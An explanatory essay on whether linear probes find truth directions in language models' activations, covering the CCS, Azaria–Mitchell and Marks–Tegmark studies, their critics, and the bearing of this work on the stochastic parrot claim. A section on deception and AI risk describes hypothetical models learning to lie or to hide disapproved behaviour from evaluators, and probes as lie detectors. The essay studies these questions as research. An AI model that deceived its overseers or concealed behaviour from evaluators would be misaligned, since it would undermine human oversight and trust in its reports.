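# Linear truth directions in language models and the stochastic parrot claim

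## The parrot claim and how researchers read a model's activations

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and it writes by picking a piece, adding it and predicting again. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. In 2022 and 2023, three studies reported that a very simple classifier can often distinguish true statements from false ones using only the numbers the model computes while processing them. The classifier relies on a truth direction, a direction in the space of those numbers along which true and false statements separate. Some people cite these results to dispute the description of language models as "stochastic parrots".

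The stochastic parrot description comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues' *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper on the risks of ever larger language models. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues also denied that the text it generates rests on a speaker's intent or on "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They argued that readers supply the coherence they see in the output, because people who read text in a language they speak cannot help imagining someone who meant something by it.

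This argument takes up about a page. Most of the paper concerns other harms: the energy and money that training consumes, web data that overrepresents dominant viewpoints, text that repeats abuse and stereotypes, and extremists who want cheap propaganda. Bender (2025) listed mainly harms of this kind when she summarised the paper in lecture slides. The dispute over truth directions does not affect that part of the paper.

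Even the short passage makes several claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 forum post, counts at least seven that people make under the label, and complains that critics who lose the argument on one can move to another without saying so. Two of the passage's claims matter for the truth probes. The first, about mechanism, is that text generation draws on no internal model of the world, so evidence from inside the language model could count against it. The second, about meaning, is that a system trained only on word forms cannot learn what they mean, and it rests on an argument about what training data contain. Bender has continued to make both claims. In *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, the student newspaper The Student Life reports on a later lecture and quotes her as saying that a model can learn only about form, and that when its output is correct "that is just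 by chance".

### Form, meaning and the octopus

The claim about meaning rests on an argument that Bender and Koller made in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a year before the stochastic parrot paper. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. If someone asks when Malala Yousafzai was born, the intent concerns a person and a date, neither of which is a piece of language.

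They place conventional meaning between the expression and the intent, as the part that stays constant across all the contexts in which people use the expression. They take no side among linguists' theories of what conventional meanings are, but they require that a conventional meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world. Truth therefore has a limited place in their account, and they also warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers make mistakes and lie.

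A model trained on text alone is given many expressions but no intents or conventional meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that the data hold too little signal for it to learn how expressions relate to either. They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at detecting statistical patterns but knows no English and has never seen the islands. In time O learns to predict B's replies very well, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

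O handles small talk well, since those replies need to do little more than fit what came before. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she does the interpreting for both of them. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks, and she begs for help making a weapon, which O can't give. GPT-2, a model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a version of her plea.

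Present-day chatbots handle the bear much better than GPT-2 did. But the argument didn't only predict bad answers. It also concerned what a model can learn from text alone, which a second example shows more plainly. In this example, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller admit that the test is ridiculous, even unfair, and say that this is the point, because anyone who knows what Java programs mean can run them, but the code alone does not include how. In their view, more code would not help, but photographs, records of interaction or labels for the relation between two sentences could let a system learn some meaning. When colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped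 to interpret those tests would have partial grounding.

The argument had been drawing replies for eighteen months before it appeared in print. One reply was that a model's internal representations might themselves be meanings. Bender and Koller answered that such representations capture similarity between words, which is only a weak reflection of meaning. They accepted that researchers find structure in these representations, and their paper cites studies that recovered subject-verb agreement and parts of sentence structure from models' internal states. They counted most of this as knowledge of form. Truth is harder to count as form, because whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on where Paris is. A classifier that could read the answer from a model's internal states would seem to have found something about the world, though how strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how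 the classifier reads those states.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The model then processes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists. These lists are the activations. The model uses the last layer's list for the last token to compute the probabilities for what comes next. In models that generate text, a token's list can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers who want to know how a model represents a whole statement usually read the list at the statement's final token, often the full stop.

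A list of two numbers specifies a point on a plane, and a list of four thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the arithmetic is the same.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on such points. In the method Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, the researcher runs many texts through a finished model, saves the activations from one layer, labels each text for some property and trains the probe to predict the label from the activations. The model does not change. Early probes predicted grammatical properties such as parts of speech. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. The truth probes use the same technique to predict a more contentious label.

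A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Because there is one weight per activation, the weights define a direction in the same space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a point lies.

Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might learn to compute the property itself, and its success would then reflect its own capacity more than the model's activations. Belinkov describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised in 2019. They replaced the real labels with random ones, which a probe can reproduce only by memorising, and measured how much better the probe did on the real ones. The gap tended to be wider for linear probes than for more complex ones. Belinkov adds that the check suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. This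 matters here because truth is a property of whole sentences.

### A worked example

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, and that four statements gave the activations below. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 1) | 6 |
| Cairo is in Egypt (true) | (2, 5) | 4 |
| Paris is in Egypt (false) | (1, 0) | −4 |
| Cairo is in France (false) | (−1, 4) | −6 |

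The average of the two true statements is (3, 3) and the average of the two false ones is (0, 2). Subtract the second from the first and the result is (3, 1). That is the truth direction, and a probe that finds its direction in this way is a mass-mean probe. (Other methods, such as logistic regression, choose the weights differently but also end up with a direction.)

A point's score is 3 times its first number plus 1 times its second, minus a threshold. The natural threshold is the value at the point halfway between the two averages, (1.5, 2.5), which is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. "Paris is in France" scores 12 + 1 − 7 = 6, and the other scores in the last column are calculated the same way. If a new statement, "Lima is in Peru", has activations (3, 2), it scores 9 + 2 − 7 = 4. This is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

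It works because each group contains one statement about Paris and one about Cairo, so the difference between the cities cancels out in the averages. Suppose the researcher had trained on only two statements, the true one about Paris and the false one about Cairo. The direction would then be (5, −3) and the threshold 0. This probe classifies both training statements correctly by a wide margin. But it gives "Cairo is in Egypt" a score of 10 − 15 = −5 and "Paris is in Egypt" a score of 5, so it gets both wrong, because its direction mixes truth with city and gives city too much weight.

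A linear probe can separate almost any labelling of a handful of statements when the activations have thousands of dimensions. Researchers therefore train a probe on many statements and measure its accuracy on others that they held back. This guards against luck, but not against an accidental pattern that runs through both sets. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a test in which the experimenters built synthetic representations that lacked a certain concept and trained a probe to find it. When the concept was uncorrelated with the feature that the representations did contain, the probe scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose as they strengthened the correlation, even though the representations still lacked the concept.

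### Decodable and used

A probe that passes all such checks and does read truth from the activations may still not have found anything that the model uses. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probing, which tests whether a property is present in a model's representations, from causal probing, which investigates how the model uses that property.

The four statements illustrate how a model's activations can contain information about truth that the model doesn't use. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number minus three times the second. This gives 4 − 3 = 1 for "Paris is in France", 1 − 0 = 1 for "Paris is in Egypt", and −13 for both Cairo statements. The probe would still separate true from false without error, but the later layers would process the true and false statements about each city identically, so the model would write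 the same thing after either one.

Belinkov attributes the problem to how probes are trained. Researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, without considering what the model was computing the activations for. He cites experiments, including some he ran with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, in which probes detected a property that didn't help with the model's task. Other researchers decoded a good deal of information from networks with random weights. But Belinkov also mentions a study in which the model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about what a model does, and then test those hypotheses by other means.

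Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction with a causal intervention, in which they change the activations while the model is running and watch the output. In the toy example, they would add the truth direction (3, 1) to the activations for "Paris is in Egypt", which moves (1, 0) to (4, 1), the point for "Paris is in France". If the model then began to treat the false statement as true, for example by raising the probability of "true" when asked for a verdict, the direction would affect its behaviour. If nothing changed, as with the later layers just imagined, the probe would have found something the model does not use. Even a successful intervention does not establish that the direction represents truth, because a direction for what most people believe might shift the verdict just as well.

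Bender and colleagues' claim about mechanism is that generated text is not grounded in a model of the world. Information about the world in a language model's activations would contradict this claim only if it influenced the model's output.

People disagree about whether the truth probes detect truth or something that correlated with truth in the statements the researchers chose. They also disagree about what a real representation of truth would show about the parrot claim. Someone could accept that a model represents truth and uses it, and so give up the claim about mechanism, but still agree with Bender and Koller that the model has never learned what a word means.

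## The case that language models represent truth

A model trained to imitate human text will reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce falsehoods that the raters can't catch. In the earliest of the three truth studies, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked whether researchers could avoid these problems by reading the answer to a yes-no question from a model's activations instead of its output. They also wanted to do this without giving the probe any correct answers, since people may not always have them.

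### A probe trained without answers

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from contrast pairs. For example, the researchers write out the question "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", run both texts through the model and save the activations. The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. A probe that detected only the last word would be useless, so Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each "Yes" text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. Both groups now have the same centre, so the last word no longer splits them into two clusters.

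The probe is linear and squeezes its score into a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers treat as the probability that the text is true. Call this number p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". The probabilities of opposite answers should sum to 1, but these sum to 1.1, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The second term is the square of the smaller probability, 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Each term penalizes a trivial solution to the other. A probe that always output 0.5 would make the first term zero but the second 0.25, while one that always output 0 would make the second term zero but the first 1. The loss reaches zero only when one answer gets 1 and the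 other gets 0. To answer the question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which here gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

This loss doesn't depend on which answers are true. A probe that gave 1 to every false answer and 0 to every true one would also reach zero loss, so Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy under both interpretations and kept the higher figure. Other properties that differ between the two halves of a pair could also satisfy the loss, as later critics proved.

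"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. For the reviews, the "true" answer was whether the writer liked the film or product. CCS averaged 71.2 percent, against 67.2 percent for asking the model directly (zero-shot prompting). Both averages leave out one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the activations contained much information that CCS missed. On GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like present-day chatbots, both methods scored below their averages, with CCS at 61.7 percent and zero-shot prompting at 56.0.

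The gain of four points is modest. Testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on gave better evidence for a general truth direction. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

Burns and colleagues then tried to make models give wrong answers while their activations still represented the right ones. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one, expecting the models to continue answering wrongly, but most didn't. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy when asked directly, while CCS on its activations went from 82.1 to 83.8. UnifiedQA's activations therefore seem to represent the right answer even when its output is wrong. But a footnote reports that *correctly* answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the drop may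 have come from the unfamiliar format and had little to do with the false content.

### Statements on unseen topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave a reason to expect a language model to represent truth. Different text tends to follow a false sentence than a true one. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer may well add that people used to believe this. A system that predicts text well should therefore keep track of whether the last sentence was true. If they are right, training on text alone could produce a representation of truth that nobody set out to teach.

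Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a set of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false statements by replacing the correct value in a table with one from another row, so that hydrogen, for example, got the atomic number 34. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe that had only learned which cities are in which countries could not use that to classify statements about animals.

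On OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, the probe averaged 71 percent accuracy at the best of the five layers tested and between 64 and 69 percent at the others. It reached 81 percent on cities and companies but only 61 percent on animals. On the newer LLaMA-2-7b, the best average was 83 percent. When OPT was shown a few labelled examples and asked whether a statement was true, its accuracy was about 54 percent, barely better than guessing.

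The probe's scores also didn't simply track the probability OPT assigned to a sentence. OPT rated "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times more probable than "The world is round and rotates", no doubt partly because the flat-Earth sentence is shorter and people write it often. The probe gave that sentence a score of 0.03 and the other 0.62. It did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Its accuracy at the best layer was 64 percent, or 71 percent after the researchers adjusted the threshold using some of those sentences.

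These results don't establish a truth direction, because the probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. It could combine activations in ways that no single direction captures. In principle, it could also have computed much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, which is why researchers prefer linear probes. Azaria and Mitchell checked this by shuffling the labels. The probe then fitted only 62.5 percent of its training data, compared with 86.4 percent for the real labels, so it wasn't powerful enough to memorise everything. Their study supports the view that activations carry information about truth across topics, but the evidence that this information lies along a line comes from other studies.

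### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for that line in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used statements so simple that the models could almost certainly classify them as true or false. Some statements place a city in a country, translate a Spanish word or compare two numbers. Other sets negate these statements with "not", swap "larger" for "smaller", or join two statements with "and" or "or".

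Before training any probe, Marks and Tegmark searched for the activations that affected the model's verdict on a statement. They gave the model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:" and saved its activations. Then they replaced Toronto with Chicago, which makes the statement false, and ran the model repeatedly, each time swapping in one saved list of activations from the Toronto run. The swaps that pushed the model towards "TRUE" were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model gave its verdict. They suspected that the activations at the end of the statement, around the full stop, stored whether it was true.

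They plotted those activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the larger models, true and false statements within each set formed separate clusters, although the plotting method did not use the labels. The direction separating true from false sometimes differed between sets. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". Both sets separated along a common direction only in the 70B model.

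Marks and Tegmark suggest that a smaller model may represent something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell this feature from truth. Training on statements together with their negations or opposites helps because the unwanted feature cancels out of the averages, as happened in the worked example when each group included both Paris and Cairo.

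Probes trained this way also worked on very different statements. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons were more than 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, with all three of the training methods Marks and Tegmark used. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary and no subject matter. A pattern specific to number comparisons would probably not help a probe judge whether "nariz" means "giraffe".

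The probability of the text might explain a probe's accuracy. A true translation is also a likely one, and someone who accepts the parrot claim would expect a model to have a direction for likely text. In the 70B model, truth and the probability of the text correlated at .85 for the plain city statements and .95 for the Spanish ones, so high accuracy on those sets can't show that a probe detects truth. The negated sets can better separate truth from probability, because the most probable way to complete "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. The correlations on those sets were −.63 for cities and −.89 for Spanish words.

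Marks and Tegmark also built a probe for probability, trained on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. It did well on the Spanish statements without negation but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on negated Spanish statements than probes trained on the city statements alone. Probability can't explain that improvement, though later tests found that truth probes still make errors on negated statements.

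### Changing the verdict

To test whether the models used the direction, Marks and Tegmark showed them two labelled Spanish translations, then a third without a label, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They repeated this after adding the truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracting it at the end of a true one. They scaled the direction so that adding it would make the probe score the average false statement the same as the average true one.

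They report the effect as a fraction of the largest change one would expect, called the normalised indirect effect. For false statements it is

(difference after the change − difference for false statements) ÷ (difference for true statements − difference for false statements)

As a hypothetical example, if the difference averages −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.35, the effect is (0.35 + 0.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.85. An effect of 0 would mean the intervention did nothing, and an effect of 1 would mean the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones.

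The table gives the results for mass-mean probes. Every number comes from Spanish translations, which none of the probes had trained on.

| Direction learned from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and their negations | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Larger than" | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
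| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations almost completely reversed the 13B model's true/false outputs on statements about Spanish words. Directions found by logistic regression on the same training statements classified the Spanish statements about as well, but had much smaller effects in that model (.33 and .52). Marks and Tegmark attribute this to logistic regression tilting its direction away from other features that overlap with truth. This tilt can improve classification, but it moves the direction away from the one the model uses.

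The last row of the table complicates Marks and Tegmark's case. A direction learned from merely likely text, with no facts in it, shifted the 13B model's verdicts by .70 and .54. In the 70B model, it was better than three of the four directions learned from facts at changing verdicts from false to true, although it was much weaker in reverse. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability correlate at .95 on these Spanish statements, which may be why it worked, but they list the result among the questions they couldn't answer.

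I think this matters more than its place in the paper suggests.

The classification results separate truth from probability, but they don't show that the model uses the direction. The interventions show that it does, but only on statements where truth and probability nearly coincide. Repeating the interventions on the negated Spanish statements, where truth and probability have a correlation of −.89, would have tested whether the model uses the direction and whether the direction tracks truth rather than probability.

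### From truth directions to the parrot claim

None of the three studies tries to refute the parrot claim. Burns and colleagues cite the stochastic parrot paper once, in a list of works on the risks of language models, and the other two papers don't cite it. Writers who use evidence from inside models to argue against the claim have mostly relied on other experiments. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) both cite studies of how models represent colours and directions, and an experiment called Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that such structured internal knowledge is "difficult to reconcile with the stochastic parrots view".

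Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and changing those activations changed the moves it predicted. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, so a model of the board may not amount to a model of the physical world. The truth studies might help here, since they use ordinary language models and statements about real places. Applied to them, the argument would run as follows:

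1. The parrot claim includes the claim about mechanism, that text generation draws on no internal model of the world.
2. Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, even on topics they did not train on.
3. The best explanation is that the activations represent whether the statements are true.
4. Moving the activations along the truth direction changes the model's output, so the model uses this representation when it generates text.
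5. A system that represents whether statements about the world are true, and uses this to generate text, draws on an internal model of at least part of the world.
6. So the claim about mechanism is false, and the parrot claim is false as it stands.

The first premise follows from what Bender and colleagues wrote, and Marks and Tegmark's transfer results support the second well, at least for simple statements and larger models. The third is easier to dispute. Marks and Tegmark's controls suggest that probability isn't the whole explanation, but they concede that they can't use their statements to distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

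The fourth premise has the same problem with likely text. It also goes beyond the experiment, in which the prompt asked for a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE". A model might use a truth direction for that task but not when writing a story or an email. Azaria and Mitchell's argument about the sun gives a reason to expect wider use, as does Goldstein and Levinstein's similar point that the next words in a physics textbook are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. But the interventions did not test whether models use the direction more widely.

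Someone could also dispute the fifth premise, because whether activations represent anything depends on philosophical criteria for representation and belief. If the premise holds, even a fairly limited representation would be enough to contradict the claim about mechanism, which denies any model of the world. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly argues that the crudest version of the parrot claim, that a model only chains tokens by their frequencies, can be true only of a system without meaningful internal states or learned representations.

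### Deception and AI risk

The same results bear on arguments about AI risk. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, the version of the parrot claim that denies models any real goals appeals to people who dismiss the idea that AI systems are becoming more like agents. They might also argue that a model can be wrong but can't lie, because nothing inside it represents a sentence as false. A truth direction would counter that argument, because if a model tracks truth separately from what it writes, it could produce a statement that it represents as false.

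Burns and colleagues suggest that an AI system trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from misleading each other, could learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect while still representing internally that it was lying. A model rewarded for human approval, they add, could learn to hide behaviour that its evaluators would dislike. In both cases, a probe might still find the truth in the activations even though the text would be a poor guide to it. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who criticise the truth probes in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, agree that reading a model's beliefs from its internal state would clearly be useful for detecting lies. Azaria and Mitchell propose that a chatbot could mark or delete sentences that a probe classifies as false.

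This reply removes one reason for dismissing the risk of deception, but a truth direction does not give a model a motive to deceive. The founding studies also did not show a model lying. Burns and colleagues say they did not test deliberate deception because they knew of no suitable setup, and their closest substitute was the experiment with wrongly answered questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) later offered a way to measure lying without a probe. It treats the answers a model gives consistently across related questions as the model's beliefs, which lets it distinguish a model that contradicts its beliefs from one that is merely mistaken.

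## The case that the probes detect something else

The argument against the claim about mechanism depends on its third premise, that the probes succeed because the activations represent truth. High accuracy on more statements of the same kind can't establish this, so critics have tested the probes on texts where truth doesn't coincide with the other properties the probes might be detecting.

### Negated statements

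Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on negated statements, because adding "not" reverses the truth of a statement and changes almost nothing else. They trained new probes on activations from three of the last layers of LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't trained on. Then they negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers.

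| Topic | Original statements | Negations | Negations, after training on some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | .81 to .83 | .37 to .41 | .53 to .60 |
| Companies | .72 to .77 | .43 to .56 | .57 to .63 |

For the last column, the training set included the original version of every test statement, along with labelled negations from the other topic. The probes still did little better than guessing. Without that help, they did worse than guessing on the negated facts. A probe that ignored the negation completely would be right only where it had been wrong about the original, which would give about .18. The probes scored between that figure and .50, so they seem to have responded to negation only weakly. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training statements. (They also reject Bender and colleagues' argument,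 so they aren't defending the parrot claim.)

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) identifies two directions that separate true statements from false ones. The general direction separates them whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-dependent direction, true and false statements swap sides when they are negative. A probe trained only on statements without "not" can't distinguish the two directions, so it learns a mixture of them.

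An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a probe's answers. The first number in each pair is the position along the general direction, and the second is the position along the polarity-dependent direction.

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| With "not" | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A mass-mean probe trained on the top row has the direction (2, 4) and a threshold of 0. It gives the true negated statement a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one a score of −2 + 8 = 6, so it misclassifies both. If the general difference were the larger one, with the true statement without "not" at (2, 1) and the other positions changed to match, the same method would classify both correctly. Training on both rows cancels the second number and leaves only the general direction, as with Marks and Tegmark's paired training sets. In a harder test, Bürger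 and colleagues' linear classifier reached 94 percent accuracy on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model itself could lie.

The balance between the general and polarity-dependent directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on negated ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. It is 1 for a perfect probe, .5 for guessing, and 0 for a probe that reverses true and false. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but scored about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers they did well on both. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth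 and the general one about 10 percent. The two were level at layer 12, and after that the general direction dominated, as expected from the arithmetic above.

So a probe on an early layer can look excellent and still not detect truth. But this doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used late layers. Their result may depend more on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, passed on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and passed on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that the failures weren't caused by using simple probes. They set a low bar, counting any AUROC above .5 as a pass. Still, the negation objection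 looks much weaker against capable recent models than it did against LLaMA 30b.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes themselves could be creating the direction. Their probes scored between .50 and .58 on statements about animals when run on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

### What labels can't separate

A probe that handled negation perfectly might still detect something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict labels, and researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. This excludes "France is hexagonal", claims about the minimum wage and other disputed statements. Among the statements that remain, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are true and commonly believed, easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these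 properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass and sand in the photographs. Researchers could test that classifier on a photograph of a cow on sand, but they can't as easily find labeled statements that separate truth from these other properties.

Researchers can rule out some of the other things a probe might be detecting, such as popular belief. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so its correct answers often differ from what many people believe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on several datasets, including TruthfulQA, and in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the AUROC was at least .75 on every dataset in its original wording. A probe for popular belief alone would probably do badly on TruthfulQA. But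 people also decided which TruthfulQA answers to label correct, and a probe for what experts accept would do well. Researchers can't rule out every alternative using only statements that people know how to label.

This objection does little to weaken the argument about mechanism, because a model that represented what scientists accept about the boiling point of water would still contain a good deal of information about water. The objection matters much more for lie detection, where a probe would need to be right about things its makers don't know.

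Probes trained without labels can also detect something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS, which uses no labels, on LLaMA 30b, pairing each statement with its negation. The loss fell almost to zero, but accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, and a CCS probe can't score below 50. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average of .97 and those with one an average of .04. It had learned to detect the negation, although Burns and colleagues' method subtracts an average to prevent this. These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can exploit differences that remain after the subtraction, but the other versions Levinstein and Herrmann tried had similar results.

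They also give a logical reason why requiring the probabilities of opposite answers to sum to 1 can't single out truth. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. The same holds if any other property replaces common belief.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, turned this worry into a theorem. Take any feature that sorts the questions into two groups, and let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Now imagine a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Putting these into the CCS loss gives

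[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0 + 0

The probe reaches the lowest possible loss, and its final answer is simply h. Truth plays no part in the calculation.

For example, suppose half the questions end with the word "Shed" and the other half with "Banana", and h is 1 for "Shed". The probe outputs 1 for the positive answer and 0 for the negative one on every "Shed" question, and the reverse on every "Banana" question. Its answers are perfectly consistent, but they indicate only which word was inserted.

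The theorem proves that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training will find it. A reader of the forum post about the paper raised a version of this problem, noting that a probe that only detected "Shed" would output 1 for both halves of the pair, which CCS penalizes heavily. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination of the inserted word and the answer. One of the researchers replied that the model seems to represent that combination along a separate direction, and mentioned plots that the paper leaves out.

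Their experiments show that training can find such probes. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and film reviews that the probe had to classify as positive or negative. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting weights. With ordinary prompts, CCS usually did well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts at random, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and in many of the runs the probe identified the inserted word every time.

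Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues next added an opinion. Each prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. CCS now predicted Alice's opinion, and its output depended little on the review. They note that the probe may instead have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

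A third experiment avoided that shortcut by never stating Alice's answer to the question being tested. The task was to identify the topic of a text. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, but they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also used no labels mostly still gave the right answer. This is better evidence that a probe can follow a character's view, although a probe that just reversed its answer for companies would produce the same result.

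In the forum post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were more than 95 percent confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and 70 percent confident that the same is true of the wider class of methods that look for consistency without labels. They also reported trying to make CCS reveal mistaken beliefs associated with political positions, but they got only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them were still 90 to 95 percent confident that CCS can find the beliefs of other people or characters, and one was 75 percent confident.

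The theorem applies to CCS but not to supervised probes. Training penalizes a supervised probe whenever it disagrees with the correct labels, and a probe that detected a randomly inserted word would agree with them only half the time. Farquhar and colleagues used a supervised probe for comparison and found that it worked well in all their experiments. Their results therefore undermine Burns and colleagues' reason for thinking that CCS finds knowledge, but do not weaken the case for the probes of Azaria and Mitchell or of Marks and Tegmark.

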